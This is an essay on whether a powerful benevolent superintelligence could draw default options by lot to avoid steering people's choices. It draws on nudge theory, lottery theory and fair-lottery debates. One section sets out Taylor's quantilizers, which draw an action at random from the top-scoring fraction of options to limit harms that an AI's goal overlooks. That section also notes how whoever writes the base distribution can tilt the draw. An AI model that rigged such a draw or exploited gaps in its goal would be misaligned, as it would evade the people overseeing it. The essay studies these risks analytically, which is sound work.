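# Randomized and arbitrary defaults as a way for a superintelligence to avoid deciding what people choose

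## Why every default influences choices, and why an AI might draw one at random

A randomized default is an option, drawn by lot, that applies to anyone who doesn't choose for themselves. Suppose a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person or institution, is benevolent and very powerful, and wants people to run their own lives. Even if it left them free to choose everything, it could still settle much of what happens to them, because many people never get round to choosing and some default must apply to them. If the superintelligence picks that default, it is partly running their lives. Drawing the default at random might avoid this, but it may only be another way of deciding.

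### Defaults and choice architecture

A default is what happens to a person who makes no active choice. A few years before 2003, a change in US tax law let employees pay for parking at work from pre-tax income. The University of Chicago told staff that it would take parking fees from pre-tax pay unless they notified the payroll office. It could as easily have kept the old arrangement and asked anyone interested to return a form. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) uses this case to show how much a default can matter. Parking cost up to $1,200 a year, returning a form takes little effort, and apparently nobody had a reason to prefer paying from taxed income, so standard economic theory predicts the same result under either plan. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Richard Thaler, an economist, both worked at the university then. They suspected that if the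 university had required a form, many professors, probably including themselves, would still not have returned it and would be paying more. This was a guess, but measured cases point the same way. At one company, initial enrolment in the retirement savings plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when enrolment became automatic with a right to opt out.

Defaults are one part of choice architecture, which is the way options are selected, ordered and presented, and which influences what people choose. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) call anyone who arranges options a choice architect. Their examples include doctors who describe treatments, designers who lay out ballots and parents who explain schools to a teenager, and they think most such people do not realize that they hold the role. They also explain that no choice architect can avoid defaults, because wherever a person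 could choose, some rule must determine what happens if she does nothing. Usually the rule is that things stay as they are, which makes it easy to overlook, but some defaults cause a change, as when a lawn mower stops because its user lets go of the handle.

Sunstein and Thaler offer several explanations for why people keep the default. People may read it as advice, assuming that somebody sensible picked it. Changing it takes effort, and they put it off. They may value a thing more once it is theirs. Often they also have no settled preference that could override the default, since few households know how much they want to save. Sunstein and Thaler say that for their purposes it hardly matters which explanation is right, but it does matter for a randomized default. People who know that an option was drawn at random have no reason to read it as advice, but switching to another option still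 takes them just as much effort.

Suppose that 60 percent of people keep whatever default they get, and that the other 40 percent choose for themselves and split evenly between two options, A and B. Then 80 percent of people end up with A if it is the default, and 20 percent do if B is. The gap of 60 percentage points equals the share of people who keep the default, which we can call its stickiness, and this holds whatever the active choosers prefer. The gap is also the same whether a committee, a dictator or a coin toss picked the default, unless people are less inclined to keep a default they know was random.

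### The cafeteria argument

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, made the general argument with an imaginary company cafeteria. Its director discovers that the order of the food influences what customers take, and she has to put it in some order. She could choose the order that, in her judgement, makes customers best off, choose one at random, or maliciously choose the one that makes them as obese as possible. They concede that the first option is paternalistic, "but would anyone advocate options 2 or 3?" They were arguing against economists who thought that a planner could avoid paternalism. Since customers can still take any dish, they concluded that even a committed libertarian should accept some steering of this kind.

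Their longer article of the same year adds a fourth strategy, giving customers what the director thinks they would choose on their own. Many opponents of paternalism would want this one, and a superintelligence that cared about people's self-rule presumably would too. Sunstein and Thaler reply that if the order of the food changes what people take, then across some range of dishes there is no prior choice for the director to copy. That makes a random default worth considering, because if people had firm preferences about everything, a well-informed ruler could set the defaults to match them.

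Sunstein and Thaler offer little argument against random arrangement itself in the longer article. The cafeteria passage repeats the rhetorical question. In the conclusion, they urge planners to avoid "random, inadvertent, arbitrary, or harmful effects" and to aim at people's welfare. They add that many social outcomes are already random, because they result from default rules whose effects nobody thought about seriously, and they call the most likely alternative to their own policy "inept neglect". They treat randomness as a kind of carelessness and do not consider a planner who has thought hard about the effects and draws lots for that reason.

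Thaler, Sunstein and Balz gave reasons against a random order nine years later, when they moved the cafeteria example to the schools of a large city. They allowed that a random order could count as "fair-minded and principled" and is "in one sense neutral". But they objected that no practical director would scatter the ingredients of a salad bar along the line or separate the hamburgers from the buns, and that if each school got its own random order, children at some schools would eat less healthily than children at others. The director can meet the first objection by drawing from a list of sensible arrangements, although somebody has to write the list. The second is harder to answer. It assumes that the director knows which orders are healthier, and in the example she does, from her experiments. If she draws anyway, some children eat less healthily because she did not want to be the one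 who chose. If she had no idea which order was better, a draw would not make their diets worse on average.

The claim that paternalism is inevitable also has a gap. Thaler and Sunstein call a policy paternalistic if the planner selects it with the goal of influencing people's choices in a way that makes them better off. A director who picks a random order has no such goal, so by this definition she avoids paternalism. She still affects what customers choose, and when Thaler and Sunstein describe paternalism as unavoidable, they mean paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices". So they have not shown that the random option is unavailable, and their case against it has to be that it is worse for the customers.

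They also don't recommend that a planner who cannot tell what is good for people choose a default at random. They suggest that the planner could set the default to what most people would choose if asked, pick the default from which the fewest people opt out, or require everyone to choose. They admit that the majority's choice may depend on the starting point. Counting opt-outs has a similar weakness, since a low count may reflect inertia as much as satisfaction.

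Even when there seems to be no default, requiring people to choose is a policy that influences what they choose. In Illinois, drivers had to say whether they wished to be organ donors before they could renew a licence, and Thaler, Sunstein and Balz report that 60 percent signed up, against a national average of 38 percent. Retirement plans that require a decision enrol more people than opt-in plans, but fewer than plans that enrol everyone automatically. Some people would also rather not choose, and someone must still decide which options to offer. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that the wording of a forced choice, or the order of its answers, can also steer people, and he finds it entirely plausible that forcing every choice would overtax their attention. A superintelligence could therefore require everyone to answer a few important questions, but it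 would need defaults for the rest.

### What changes with a superintelligence

The cafeteria director has excuses that a superintelligence would lack. She knows a general tendency but little about any one customer. Her customers can often eat elsewhere, and Sunstein and Thaler note that competition limits what a director can do, though less so where the cafeteria has some monopoly, as in a school or dormitory. Other people set the defaults outside her cafeteria. New Jersey and Pennsylvania once gave motorists opposite defaults on the right to sue, and most drivers in each state kept what they got, but no single person had decided for both states. A superintelligence that set defaults for everyone would have a monopoly over all of these choices.

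A cafeteria director without data can honestly say that she never expected the puddings to sell so well, but a superintelligence might predict who would keep a given default and how it would turn out for them. It could then set a different default for each person. Koralus objects to such centrally controlled personalization because people who all receive different nudges (influences on behaviour that leave every option open) lack the shared experience they would need to criticize a policy together. The superintelligence could not claim ignorance by doing nothing, either, because it could foresee the results of that too.

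Koralus resists the idea that choice architecture is inevitable. The streets of many old towns grew up without a planner, and he sees little point in calling that urban planning. He also thinks that any government that isn't totalitarian must distinguish between what it does and what it fails to stop. This argument has some force for a government with limited powers, but less for an entity that foresees every street and could move any of them. Still, a superintelligence bound by strict rules about where it may intervene could say that some arrangements were not its own.

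Existing AI systems already influence choices in this way on a small scale. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) cites Facebook's News Feed, which according to a 2015 account showed each user around 300 posts a day out of some 1,500 candidates. The paper describes a choice architect, human or machine, as a selector that takes a set of possible defaults {A, B, C, …, n} and picks the one most likely to achieve an objective fixed beforehand. Mills and Sætra know of no conscious nudging that lacked an objective. It would be odd for such a system to pick a default at random, because it could rank the options but would not use the ranking. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives more ordinary examples. A chatbot that answers a question about the "most important" political issues can anchor the user to the topics it lists,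 and a company that publishes sample uses of its model sets a default for how people use it.

### Causing, intending and being answerable

Whether a draw would help depends on what makes someone the author of an outcome. The word covers at least three relations between a designer and what people end up with:

- **Causing.** The outcome would have been different if the designer had arranged things differently.
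- **Intending.** The designer chose the arrangement because of the outcome it would bring about.
- **Being answerable.** Other people may rightly demand a justification for the outcome from the designer, and blame the designer if there is none.

Causing an outcome, intending it and being responsible for it are often separate. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message caused the injury and is responsible for it, but did not intend it. Sunstein, in a passage that Koralus quotes, lists a sunny day and a gust of wind among the influences "for which no human being may have responsibility", so a choice can have a cause for which nobody is responsible. Mills and Sætra hold that when a machine selects the nudge, the humans behind the machine remain responsible. The difference between causing and intending matters most for AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*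 (2024) argues that most real-world AI systems that deal with people will affect their preferences whether or not anyone intends it, and that preventing unwanted influence is much harder than producing a chosen kind.

Foresight makes the three relations harder to distinguish. A doctor who prescribes a drug knowing that it will cause nausea does not intend the nausea, but she is still answerable for it. A superintelligence would likewise foresee the effects of every default it set, so having no bad intentions would not settle whether it was answerable for them.

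### Three ways to hand over the choice

One proposal is to draw the default by lot from a stated list of options, so that nobody selects the winning option for its effect on people. The philosopher Peter Stone calls this the sanitizing effect of a lottery, because it keeps all reasons, good and bad, out of the decision. If the superintelligence cannot predict the draw, it does not foresee which option will win, but it still causes the outcome by writing the list and running the lottery. It also has to decide whether to draw once for everybody or separately for each person. With separate draws at even odds between two options, it cannot predict which one a particular person will get, but it knows that about half the population will start with each, and in that sense it has chosen the split.

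People may also hope that choosing at random will spare them from answering for the result. The studies in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) let participants leave a hard choice, such as who should receive an organ, undecided. The results suggest that people sometimes turn to random methods largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps also to avoid personal responsibility. Even if they do want to avoid responsibility, others may still hold them responsible.

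Another proposal is sortition, in which the superintelligence picks people by lot and those people set the default. They are free to favour particular outcomes, and they can explain their reasons to their neighbours. The aim is to make human beings answerable for the default instead of the superintelligence. Whether this works depends on how freely they decide. If the superintelligence briefs them, words the question and can predict their verdict from the names it has drawn, much of the decision may still be its own.

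The remaining proposal is an arbitrary default, set without chance by a rule unrelated to the merits of the options, such as picking the first in the alphabet. Like a random draw, it is meant to keep the AI's intentions from determining the default, but it takes less effort and anyone can check it. However, a superintelligence would know which option the rule picks before adopting it, and it could have adopted another rule, such as picking the last in the alphabet or the oldest option. It can claim not to have chosen the default only if it did not pick the rule for its result, and an outsider would find that hard to establish.

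Hardly anyone seems to have written about a superintelligence that uses chance in any of these ways. Writers on nudging mention random arrangement mostly to dismiss it. Koralus, who shares the worry about centrally controlled AI, instead proposes AI systems that ask people questions and help them reach their own judgements. *What kind of AI god should we create*, a forum post, comes closer by describing four roles for a benevolent AI ruler, which differ in how much it controls. The Optimizer makes all significant decisions, the Caretaker leaves people most choices but secures the critical ones, the Guide only advises, and the Parent steps in only to prevent catastrophe. None of the four descriptions involves chance, although even the Guide would have to put its advice in some order.

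## What a lottery takes out of a decision

In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Peter Stone bases a general theory of lotteries on their sanitizing effect, which is to keep reasons, good and bad, out of a decision. An official who fills a post by lot can favour neither her cousin nor the ablest applicant. By Stone's test, a lottery makes sense when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

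The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2012), reviewing the book, finds two main uses of lotteries in it. One is to break ties when reasons run out, as when several people have equally good claims to something only one can have. The other, which Vermeule calls precautionary, is for cases where good reasons exist but the risk of corruption or partisanship is so high that deciding without any reasons is safer.

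Precaution against bad reasons justifies a lottery less often than one might think. Suppose an official has two applicants and picks the better one with probability p. A coin picks the better one half the time, so it improves the appointments only if bad reasons have pushed p below one half. But bad reasons can also do other harm, since applicants may waste money on bribes and the losers may stop trusting the office. If the better applicant is worth d more than the other, and this other harm is h, the coin is preferable when h is greater than (p − ½)d. For an official who is right 80 percent of the time, h must exceed 0.3d.

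The further harm can be large even when the official is honest and uses a sensible criterion. In *Taming Chance*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1987) imagines an army that considers physical ability the only relevant criterion for service. It might still draw lots, because men have been known to mutilate themselves to avoid being soldiers. A medical school that values professional experience might draw lots so that applicants don't spend years collecting points. In these cases the lottery excludes a good criterion because people would respond to it in wasteful ways.

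### The blind break

Oliver Dowlen reached a similar theory in *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008). He calls the draw a "blind break", a gap in the procedure where human judgement has no influence. He describes what happens in the gap as "arational", meaning that it involves no reasons, whereas an irrational decision goes against them. In *Sorting Out Sortition* (2009), he argues that lots are best used in politics where this feature does the most good. He puts more weight than Stone does on power, and says the main reason to select officials by lot is to stop any person or group from controlling the selection.

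The idea of a break helps show what people do before and after it. Before a draw, somebody has to decide to hold one, list the options, set the odds and match the options with the possible results, for instance by saying that heads means A. Elster points out that people cannot always use another lottery to do the matching, since that lottery would need its own. Stone, in comments on *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?*, a blog post by the lottery advocate Conall Boyle, sees no contradiction in having good reasons to use a process that excludes reasons. The reasons for holding a draw are second-order, while the reasons for preferring one option are first-order. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but another commenter objected that the possible results and their weights "still have to be set", and first-order reasons can influence how people set them.

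The protection also ends once the result is known. An *Equality by Lot* blog review of Stone's book quotes him as conceding this, and the reviewer concludes that lots would do little to prevent corruption in a legislature, because outsiders could bribe the members after the draw. A randomized default has the same weakness, because after the draw the superintelligence still decides how much effort it takes to switch, how to describe the alternatives and when to hold the next draw.

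How options are matched with results matters more when one party knows much more than the others. Stone defines a lottery as a process whose result nobody can predict from the available information, so whether something is a lottery can depend on who is trying to predict it. Elster discusses a theological version of this problem. Thomas Gataker, an English clergyman who published a treatise on lots in 1619, noted that people often let an unknown past event settle a matter. Since even God cannot change the past, he argued, such lots cannot in general show God's particular will. Elster replies that God would know what had happened and could influence which option people matched with which result. In the same way, a superintelligence that could predict a coin toss could get the option it wanted by deciding which side stood for it. Elster suggests letting one party name the event and another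 do the matching. This works here only if the superintelligence cannot predict how the other party will match options with results.

Some scholars doubt that keeping reasons out of a decision explains everything lotteries do. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, by Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, describes a dispute between monists, who trace all the benefits of lotteries to one property, and pluralists, who think there are several. Dowlen and Stone are monists. They accept that people sometimes toss a coin only because it is quick and cheap, but compare this to using a knife as a paperweight. The blog reviewer raises a harder case. A large random sample of citizens resembles the whole population, which is a positive reason to draw lots and seems unrelated to excluding bad reasons. Stone could reply that the sample resembles the population because nobody's reasons affected who got in. This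 explains how the resemblance arises, but the person holding the draw still wants it for its own sake, so the reviewer seems right here. A superintelligence might likewise give people different random defaults to compare how they fare, using the draw as an experiment.

### Picking, indifference and indeterminacy

When there are no reasons to prefer one option, a draw has no reasons to exclude. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described this situation in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). In their sense, people choose when differences in their preferences determine which option they take. Ullmann-Margalit later illustrated the contrast with a bowl of identical candies, from which you may take only one and would rather have one than none. Since nothing favours any particular candy, you pick one rather than choose it.

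Picking differs from drawing lots because it leaves room for causes that someone else can exploit, as the cafeteria director could with the order of the food. A person who picks a candy probably takes one near her hand, and whoever filled the bowl could have put a particular candy there. A proper draw replaces these causes with one that nobody controls. Stone's *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014) lists picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as separate ways of deciding when reasons don't settle a matter. In his comments on Boyle's post, Stone explained that a person who makes a judgement call thinks there are good reasons for her decision but cannot really say what they are.

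Elster distinguishes indifference from indeterminate preferences. A person is indifferent when she has compared the options and found them equal, either because they are identical, like two cans of the same soup, or because their differences exactly cancel out. Her preferences are indeterminate when she cannot complete the comparison. Two careers may differ in so many ways that she has no rate at which to trade one advantage for another, or she may be unable to put probabilities on how each would turn out. An extra $10 a month from one employer should decide her choice between two jobs if she is indifferent, but it probably won't if she cannot compare them, as with a career in music and one in law.

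In a common intermediate case, the options look equal after all the investigation that is worth doing. An employer may know that one of 50 qualified applicants is the best, but also that identifying her would cost more than it is worth. Elster thinks random selection is reasonable here and that rejected applicants have no right to a more detailed assessment.

A superintelligence would be in this position less often than an employer, because it can work things out with less effort. But its investigation may still burden the people it studies. Elster similarly thinks that most custody disputes between two fit parents have no determinate answer, and that even where one exists, the legal fight to find it can hurt the child more than a coin toss would. A superintelligence might have to watch a person closely to learn which default suits her, and she might prefer a slightly worse default to being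 watched. Exact ties would probably be rare for a superintelligence, but indeterminate preferences would remain, since no amount of computing can reveal how a person ranks two careers if she has no ranking.

### What a benevolent superintelligence would be keeping out

For many other defaults, a superintelligence would know which option was better for most people. Stone's test then seems to count against a draw. If the superintelligence is right 99 percent of the time, tossing a coin between two options gives up 0.49d on average, where d is the difference in value between them. And if it is benevolent, there is no favouritism for the draw to prevent.

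In one of Elster's examples, a teacher grades 50 papers correctly and then, to spare the feelings of students with a B, gives a B to one in ten of the A papers at random. Elster expects that some students with a B would insist on getting their correct grade, because they would know that a correct ranking existed. People who ended up with a poor default could similarly complain that the superintelligence knew which option was better and drew lots anyway. The complaint would be weaker if the superintelligence had avoided working out which option was best, but that is harder to justify when finding out would take little effort.

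One answer is that people may disagree about what "better" means. The calculation with p and d assumes a standard that everyone shares. Vermeule thinks Stone neglects cases where people disagree intractably about what counts as a good reason, and where those who favour need, merit or some other criterion might all accept a lottery as their second choice. Suppose a superintelligence has to decide whether schools teach religion to children whose parents express no wish. It could know every relevant fact and still have no answer that all parents would accept. This is a good argument for a lottery, but it applies only to some defaults. Few people would want a lottery to decide whether their savings go into a fund with high fees or an otherwise identical one with low fees.

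Another answer is that people cannot check the superintelligence's reasons. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, argues that one condition of justice, fair treatment, depends on the intentions of whoever hands out the good, which cannot be seen from who gets it. He concludes that fair treatment in particular requires publicity. If a superintelligence picks option A, an outsider sees the same result whether it meant to help people or to make them dependent. A public draw would at least show that no hidden motive had picked A over the others on the list. People would not need the draw if the superintelligence could explain its reasons in a form they could verify. But its reasons might be like a judgement call in Stone's sense, sound but impossible to explain to anyone else.

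For this purpose, people have to be able to trust the draw. In an example from Elster, only ten of the 20 pupils in a class can receive some good, and somebody matches their names with a patternless string of ten zeros and ten ones. Unless the string was chosen at random, the pupils might suspect that someone had picked it to favour a friend. A draw also doesn't show whether the options are good. If every option would make people dependent, the one drawn will too. The argument from checking is therefore strongest when people have examined each option and found it acceptable, but cannot tell why the superintelligence would prefer one of them.

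A third answer is that people may object to being steered at all, however good the reasons. This objection fits Stone's test, because a reason can be bad without being mistaken. An employer may correctly predict that an applicant will soon have children, and most people would still want her to ignore that prediction. Someone who thinks a ruler should never push people towards its idea of a good life could count all the superintelligence's reasons for preferring an option as bad in this way. The draw would then pass the test even if p were 1.

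The draw removes only part of what such a person objects to. It prevents the superintelligence from steering people towards an option because it prefers that option. People who never choose will still end up with the default, however it was picked, and the superintelligence keeps the rest of its power. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone explain that lots can help to break up concentrations of power, since no faction can fill a randomly selected body with its supporters. Medieval Italian city republics used lots this way, but they had several factions, each with an interest in making sure the others obeyed the draw. A single superintelligence that wrote the list, ran the draw and enforced the result would have no such rival.

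A lottery could also protect people if the superintelligence's reasons are wrong. Even a benevolent superintelligence may misunderstand what is good for people, and its measure of welfare may leave something out. But a draw among all the options also discards everything the superintelligence has got right. It would make more sense to use most of its knowledge and randomize only enough to limit the damage from a mistake.

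### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed a procedure of this sort in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that she was concerned with AI systems whose goals omit something their operators care about, such as a system that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A system that maximizes expected utility, its average score over the possible results, may find an odd action that scores well because of the omission. A quantilizer instead draws an action at random from the best-scoring fraction q.

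Taylor's procedure starts from a base distribution γ, which gives every possible action a probability. It could, for example, reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. The system ranks the actions by expected utility and selects from the top until the selected actions have a total probability of q under γ. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. With q = 1 it follows the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

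The bound on harm takes two steps. The actions in the top group have a total base probability of q, so the system must divide each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. An action in the group therefore gets the probability γ(a)/q. An action at the cut-off may get less than this, and the actions below it get nothing. So no action's new probability, Q(a), is greater than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function overlooks, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

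Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from following the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions, one of which does 1,000 units of overlooked harm. Drawing from all of them causes 10 units of harm on average. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the ten highest-ranked actions. If the harmful action is among these, it comes up one time in ten, and the average harm is 100 units, which is exactly the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer. A maximizer does 1,000 units of harm if the harmful action ranks first.

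Taylor also showed that a quantilizer is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. To keep expected harm within 1/q times the base level whichever actions are harmful, a strategy must never give an action more than 1/q times its base probability. If it did, and only that action were harmful, expected harm would exceed the limit. A quantilizer gets the highest expected utility under this cap by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

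A superintelligence could set defaults by ranking the options and drawing one at random from the best tenth. People would lose much less than if it drew from the whole list. But the guarantee covers only overlooked harm, so it does not help someone who objects to being steered, since the superintelligence's own ratings determine which options are in the draw.

The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the harm from each decision is separate, the total stays within ten times the base level. But some disasters happen only if several unusual decisions coincide. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes three draws can make a particular combination 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. This matters for a ruler that sets thousands of interacting defaults. *Quantilal control for finite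 MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, using an assumption about the independence of costs.

The bound is useful only if the expected harm under the base distribution is small, because the method can multiply that harm by up to ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a big heap that contains one rotten apple, and then asks where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is the obvious source. The idea in *When to use quantilization* is that people who write down a goal may forget some possible failures but should account for the mistakes they often make themselves. But what people do now depends partly on the defaults they already have. If most workers save 3 percent of their pay because a payroll office once set that rate, a base distribution taken from their behaviour would give 3 percent a high probability.

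Equal probabilities do not avoid the problem either. With three options, each has a one-in-three chance. If whoever writes the list splits one option into two nearly identical versions, the chance of drawing one of those versions rises to one in two.

The person who sets the base distribution can have more influence over a quantilizer than over a simple draw. Suppose the superintelligence ranks a certain group of options at the top, and their base probabilities add up to s. A 0.1-quantilizer then draws one of them with probability s/0.1, up to a maximum of 1. If s is 1 percent, one of them is chosen 10 percent of the time. If somebody raises s to 10 percent, one of them is chosen every time. A change of 9 percentage points in the base distribution raises their chance by 90 points, and the multiplier is the same 1/q that appears in the bound on harm. A superintelligence that both ranked the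 options and wrote the base distribution could settle the result before the draw.

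## When a lottery is just

People also defend lotteries as just. When two people have equally good claims to something that only one of them can have, a draw gives both the same chance, and many philosophers think we owe them that. If the argument applied to defaults, a superintelligence might have a duty to draw lots even when it had excellent reasons for preferring one option.

### Diamond's example

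The economist Peter Diamond published the standard example in 1967. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. The government can give the good to A or toss a fair coin for it. The good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and going without is worth 0. If the government gives the good to A, the utilities are (1, 0). If it tosses the coin, they are (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so each citizen has an expected utility of ½. The expected total is 1 either way.

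Diamond was criticizing John Harsanyi, an economist who had argued in 1955 that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's proof assumes that society's preferences obey the independence axiom, under which a society that ranks one option above another must still do so after mixing each with the same third option at the same odds. A society that cares equally about A and B is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the axiom makes it indifferent between (1, 0) and the coin toss. Yet many people think the toss is better, because it gives B a chance. The toss is fairer ex ante (in the chances people have before the draw), but the two policies are equally unfair ex post (in what people hold afterwards), since one citizen has the good and the other has nothing.

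Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do not make an allocation fairer. Even if randomness had some value, he added, nobody would need to create more of it, because accidents of birth and personal history already amount to a "great biological lottery". He thought that using genetic engineering to redistribute everyone's genes at random would be no morally better than keeping the genes people were born with, and Epstein and Segal expect most people to agree. A related objection is that the argument for tossing a coin still applies after the toss. Once A has won, there are still two identical people and one good, so the government should apparently toss again, and it will never hand the good over.

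Epstein and Segal answer both objections by counting the chances that people have already had. Before a coin toss, A and B have equal rights to the good, but once A has won, they no longer do. Natural chance counts in the same way, so if people have already had an equal chance through nature, another toss may add nothing.

They also show that a preference for coin tosses can be consistent. They replace the independence axiom with two weaker assumptions. One is that if society is indifferent between two options, it does not matter which of them gets the larger probability in a lopsided gamble. The other is that society prefers an even gamble to either option alone when it is indifferent between the options but its members are on opposite sides. Together with some standard conditions, these make social welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple version for two people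 is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. With λ = ½, giving the good to A scores ½ and tossing a fair coin scores ¾. A coin weighted two to one scores about 0.72. If λ were 1, W would equal (u₁ + u₂)² and all three policies would score 1, as Harsanyi held.

Respecting a draw can mean passing up an allocation that scores better once the result is known, as Epstein and Segal show with a second example. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and both together are worth 3. Society ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which scores 7 × 7 = 49. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would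 produce 10 × 3 = 30, so a ruler who recalculated after the toss would abandon the plan. Epstein and Segal avoid this by giving the winner's utility extra weight after the toss, because the loser has had her chance.

That seems harsh to the loser. A superintelligence that draws a default and then sees some people do badly will have reason to compensate them or draw again. On Epstein and Segal's view, it should decide before the draw what the losers will get, and keep to that.

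### Broome's theory

Epstein and Segal assume that people prefer the toss, but they do not explain why it is fairer. The philosopher John Broome has offered the best-known explanation. He starts from claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because we owe it to them. If one of two patients is a surgeon who will go on to save others, that is a reason to treat her, but we don't obviously owe her treatment for that reason.

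As Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, sets out the theory, people receive fair treatment when a distribution satisfies their claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the strengths of the claims, person x should get the fraction

Sₓ / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

of the good. Two people with equal claims to some grain should get half each. But half a donor heart is useless to anyone, so Broome suggests giving the whole heart to the winner of a lottery and using the same fraction as each person's chance. He calls the chance a "surrogate satisfaction".

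If Ann's claim to the heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, her chance should be 2/3 and his 1/3. With three claimants whose claims have strengths 4, 3 and 1, the chances are 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent. If the person with the weakest claim drops out, the other two chances rise to about 57 and 43 percent, since only the ratios between claims matter.

Weighted lotteries sometimes give the good to the person with the weaker claim, and Broome accepts that this is a loss. Whether a lottery is worth that loss depends on how far apart the claims are. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, describes a view on which a lottery is right when the claims stand at 51 to 49 but not when they stand at 99 to 1.

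A short calculation helps to explain why. Suppose two claims have strengths s and 1 − s, where s is the larger. Giving the good to the stronger claimant satisfies a claim of strength s, while a lottery weighted by claim strength satisfies s² + (1 − s)² on average. The difference is (1 − s)(2s − 1), which is 0.0098 in both of Fumagalli's cases, but the lottery gives the weaker claimant a 49 percent chance in one case and a 1 percent chance in the other.

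Piller (2016), in *Treating Broome Fairly*, thinks most critics have misunderstood Broome's theory. In that theory, fairness concerns only how people's claims fare relative to one another, so withholding a good from everybody can be perfectly fair. A debtor who burned the money he owed to two people would wrong both, but he would not be unfair to one compared with the other. A lottery always leaves some unfairness because it gives the good to one person and not the other. We accept this because letting the good go to waste would be worse. Broome's own summary is also narrower than the formula suggests. He recommends a lottery when it is important to be fair and the claims are "equal or roughly equal".

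Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, objects to weighing chances against outcomes. He accepts that entering people in a lottery may add some fairness, but he ranks any such gain strictly below fairness in outcomes. On his view, a lottery could only settle a choice between equally fair outcomes, so in the 51–49 case the stronger claimant would get the good.

Broome argues against restricting lotteries to ties. If lotteries were right only when claims are exactly equal, the tiniest difference in strength would outweigh all the fairness a lottery adds, so fairness would matter implausibly little. Piller finds this convincing, but admits that it would not persuade someone who denies that a lottery adds any fairness when claims differ slightly. Still, the argument shows that under Lazenby's ranking, a difference in claims too small for anyone to care about would be enough to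 deny the weaker claimant any chance.

Broome's theory also has an awkward result when a rescuer can save either five people or one. The philosopher John Taurek made this problem famous in 1977 by asking whether the numbers should count. Lazenby explains that, for Broome, the fairest method is to toss a coin, since all six then have the same chance. Broome can still say we should save the five, because on his theory it is sometimes right to be unfair.

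Other philosophers would give larger groups better odds. If each of the six contributes an equal share, the five have a 5/6 chance. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, consider a case with many small groups, in which a rescuer can save either a group of 500 or one of 500 separate pairs. The large group makes up a third of the 1,500 people in danger, so a lottery that gives everyone equal influence picks it a third of the time. Otherwise it saves only two people, so on average it saves about 168 when it could save 500. Tank and colleagues conclude that such lotteries can be more or less fair in this respect, but that no sharp threshold separates the acceptable ones from the rest. The same would happen if a ruler used such a lottery to choose a common default from the options people favoured. If enough options had only two supporters each,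 one of them would usually win.

### Whether anyone can calculate the weights

In 2015, James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raised a practical objection to weighted lotteries, which Sharadin sets out and answers. Suppose Ann will die without a medicine, and Bryant will lose a finger without it. Ann's claim is much stronger, but a weighted lottery has to give each of them a specific chance. If Charles, who would lose an arm, takes Bryant's place, he should have a better chance than Bryant had, but nobody can say how much better. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that fairness cannot require what is impossible or nearly so, and therefore does not require weighted lotteries.

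Sharadin replies that the problem would affect the division of grain just as much, and hardly anyone doubts that people with stronger claims should get more grain. He also points out that we often know the ratio between two claims without knowing how strong either is. If Ann and Amy will both die without the medicine, their claims are equal and they should have equal chances. Where we don't know the ratio, he thinks the fault is in our knowledge, not the theory. Similarly, using Bayes's rule to revise a belief requires knowing exactly how confident we were beforehand. Hardly anybody knows this, but we keep the rule and approximate it.

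When one person might lose an arm and another a finger, Piller would accept any lottery that gives the first person about a 75 to 98 percent chance of winning. He explains that greater precision may be unavailable because standard measures of utility resemble temperature scales, on which it makes no sense to say that one thing is twice as hot as another.

Sharadin's defence works if the ratio exists and we just can't find it. A superintelligence would presumably find it more easily than we can. But if nothing fixes the ratio more precisely than Piller's range, more computing power won't help, and the superintelligence would have to choose a figure. It could defend giving the person with the finger a 2 percent chance or a 25 percent chance, so it would make much of the decision itself by setting the odds.

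### What a chance is worth to the loser

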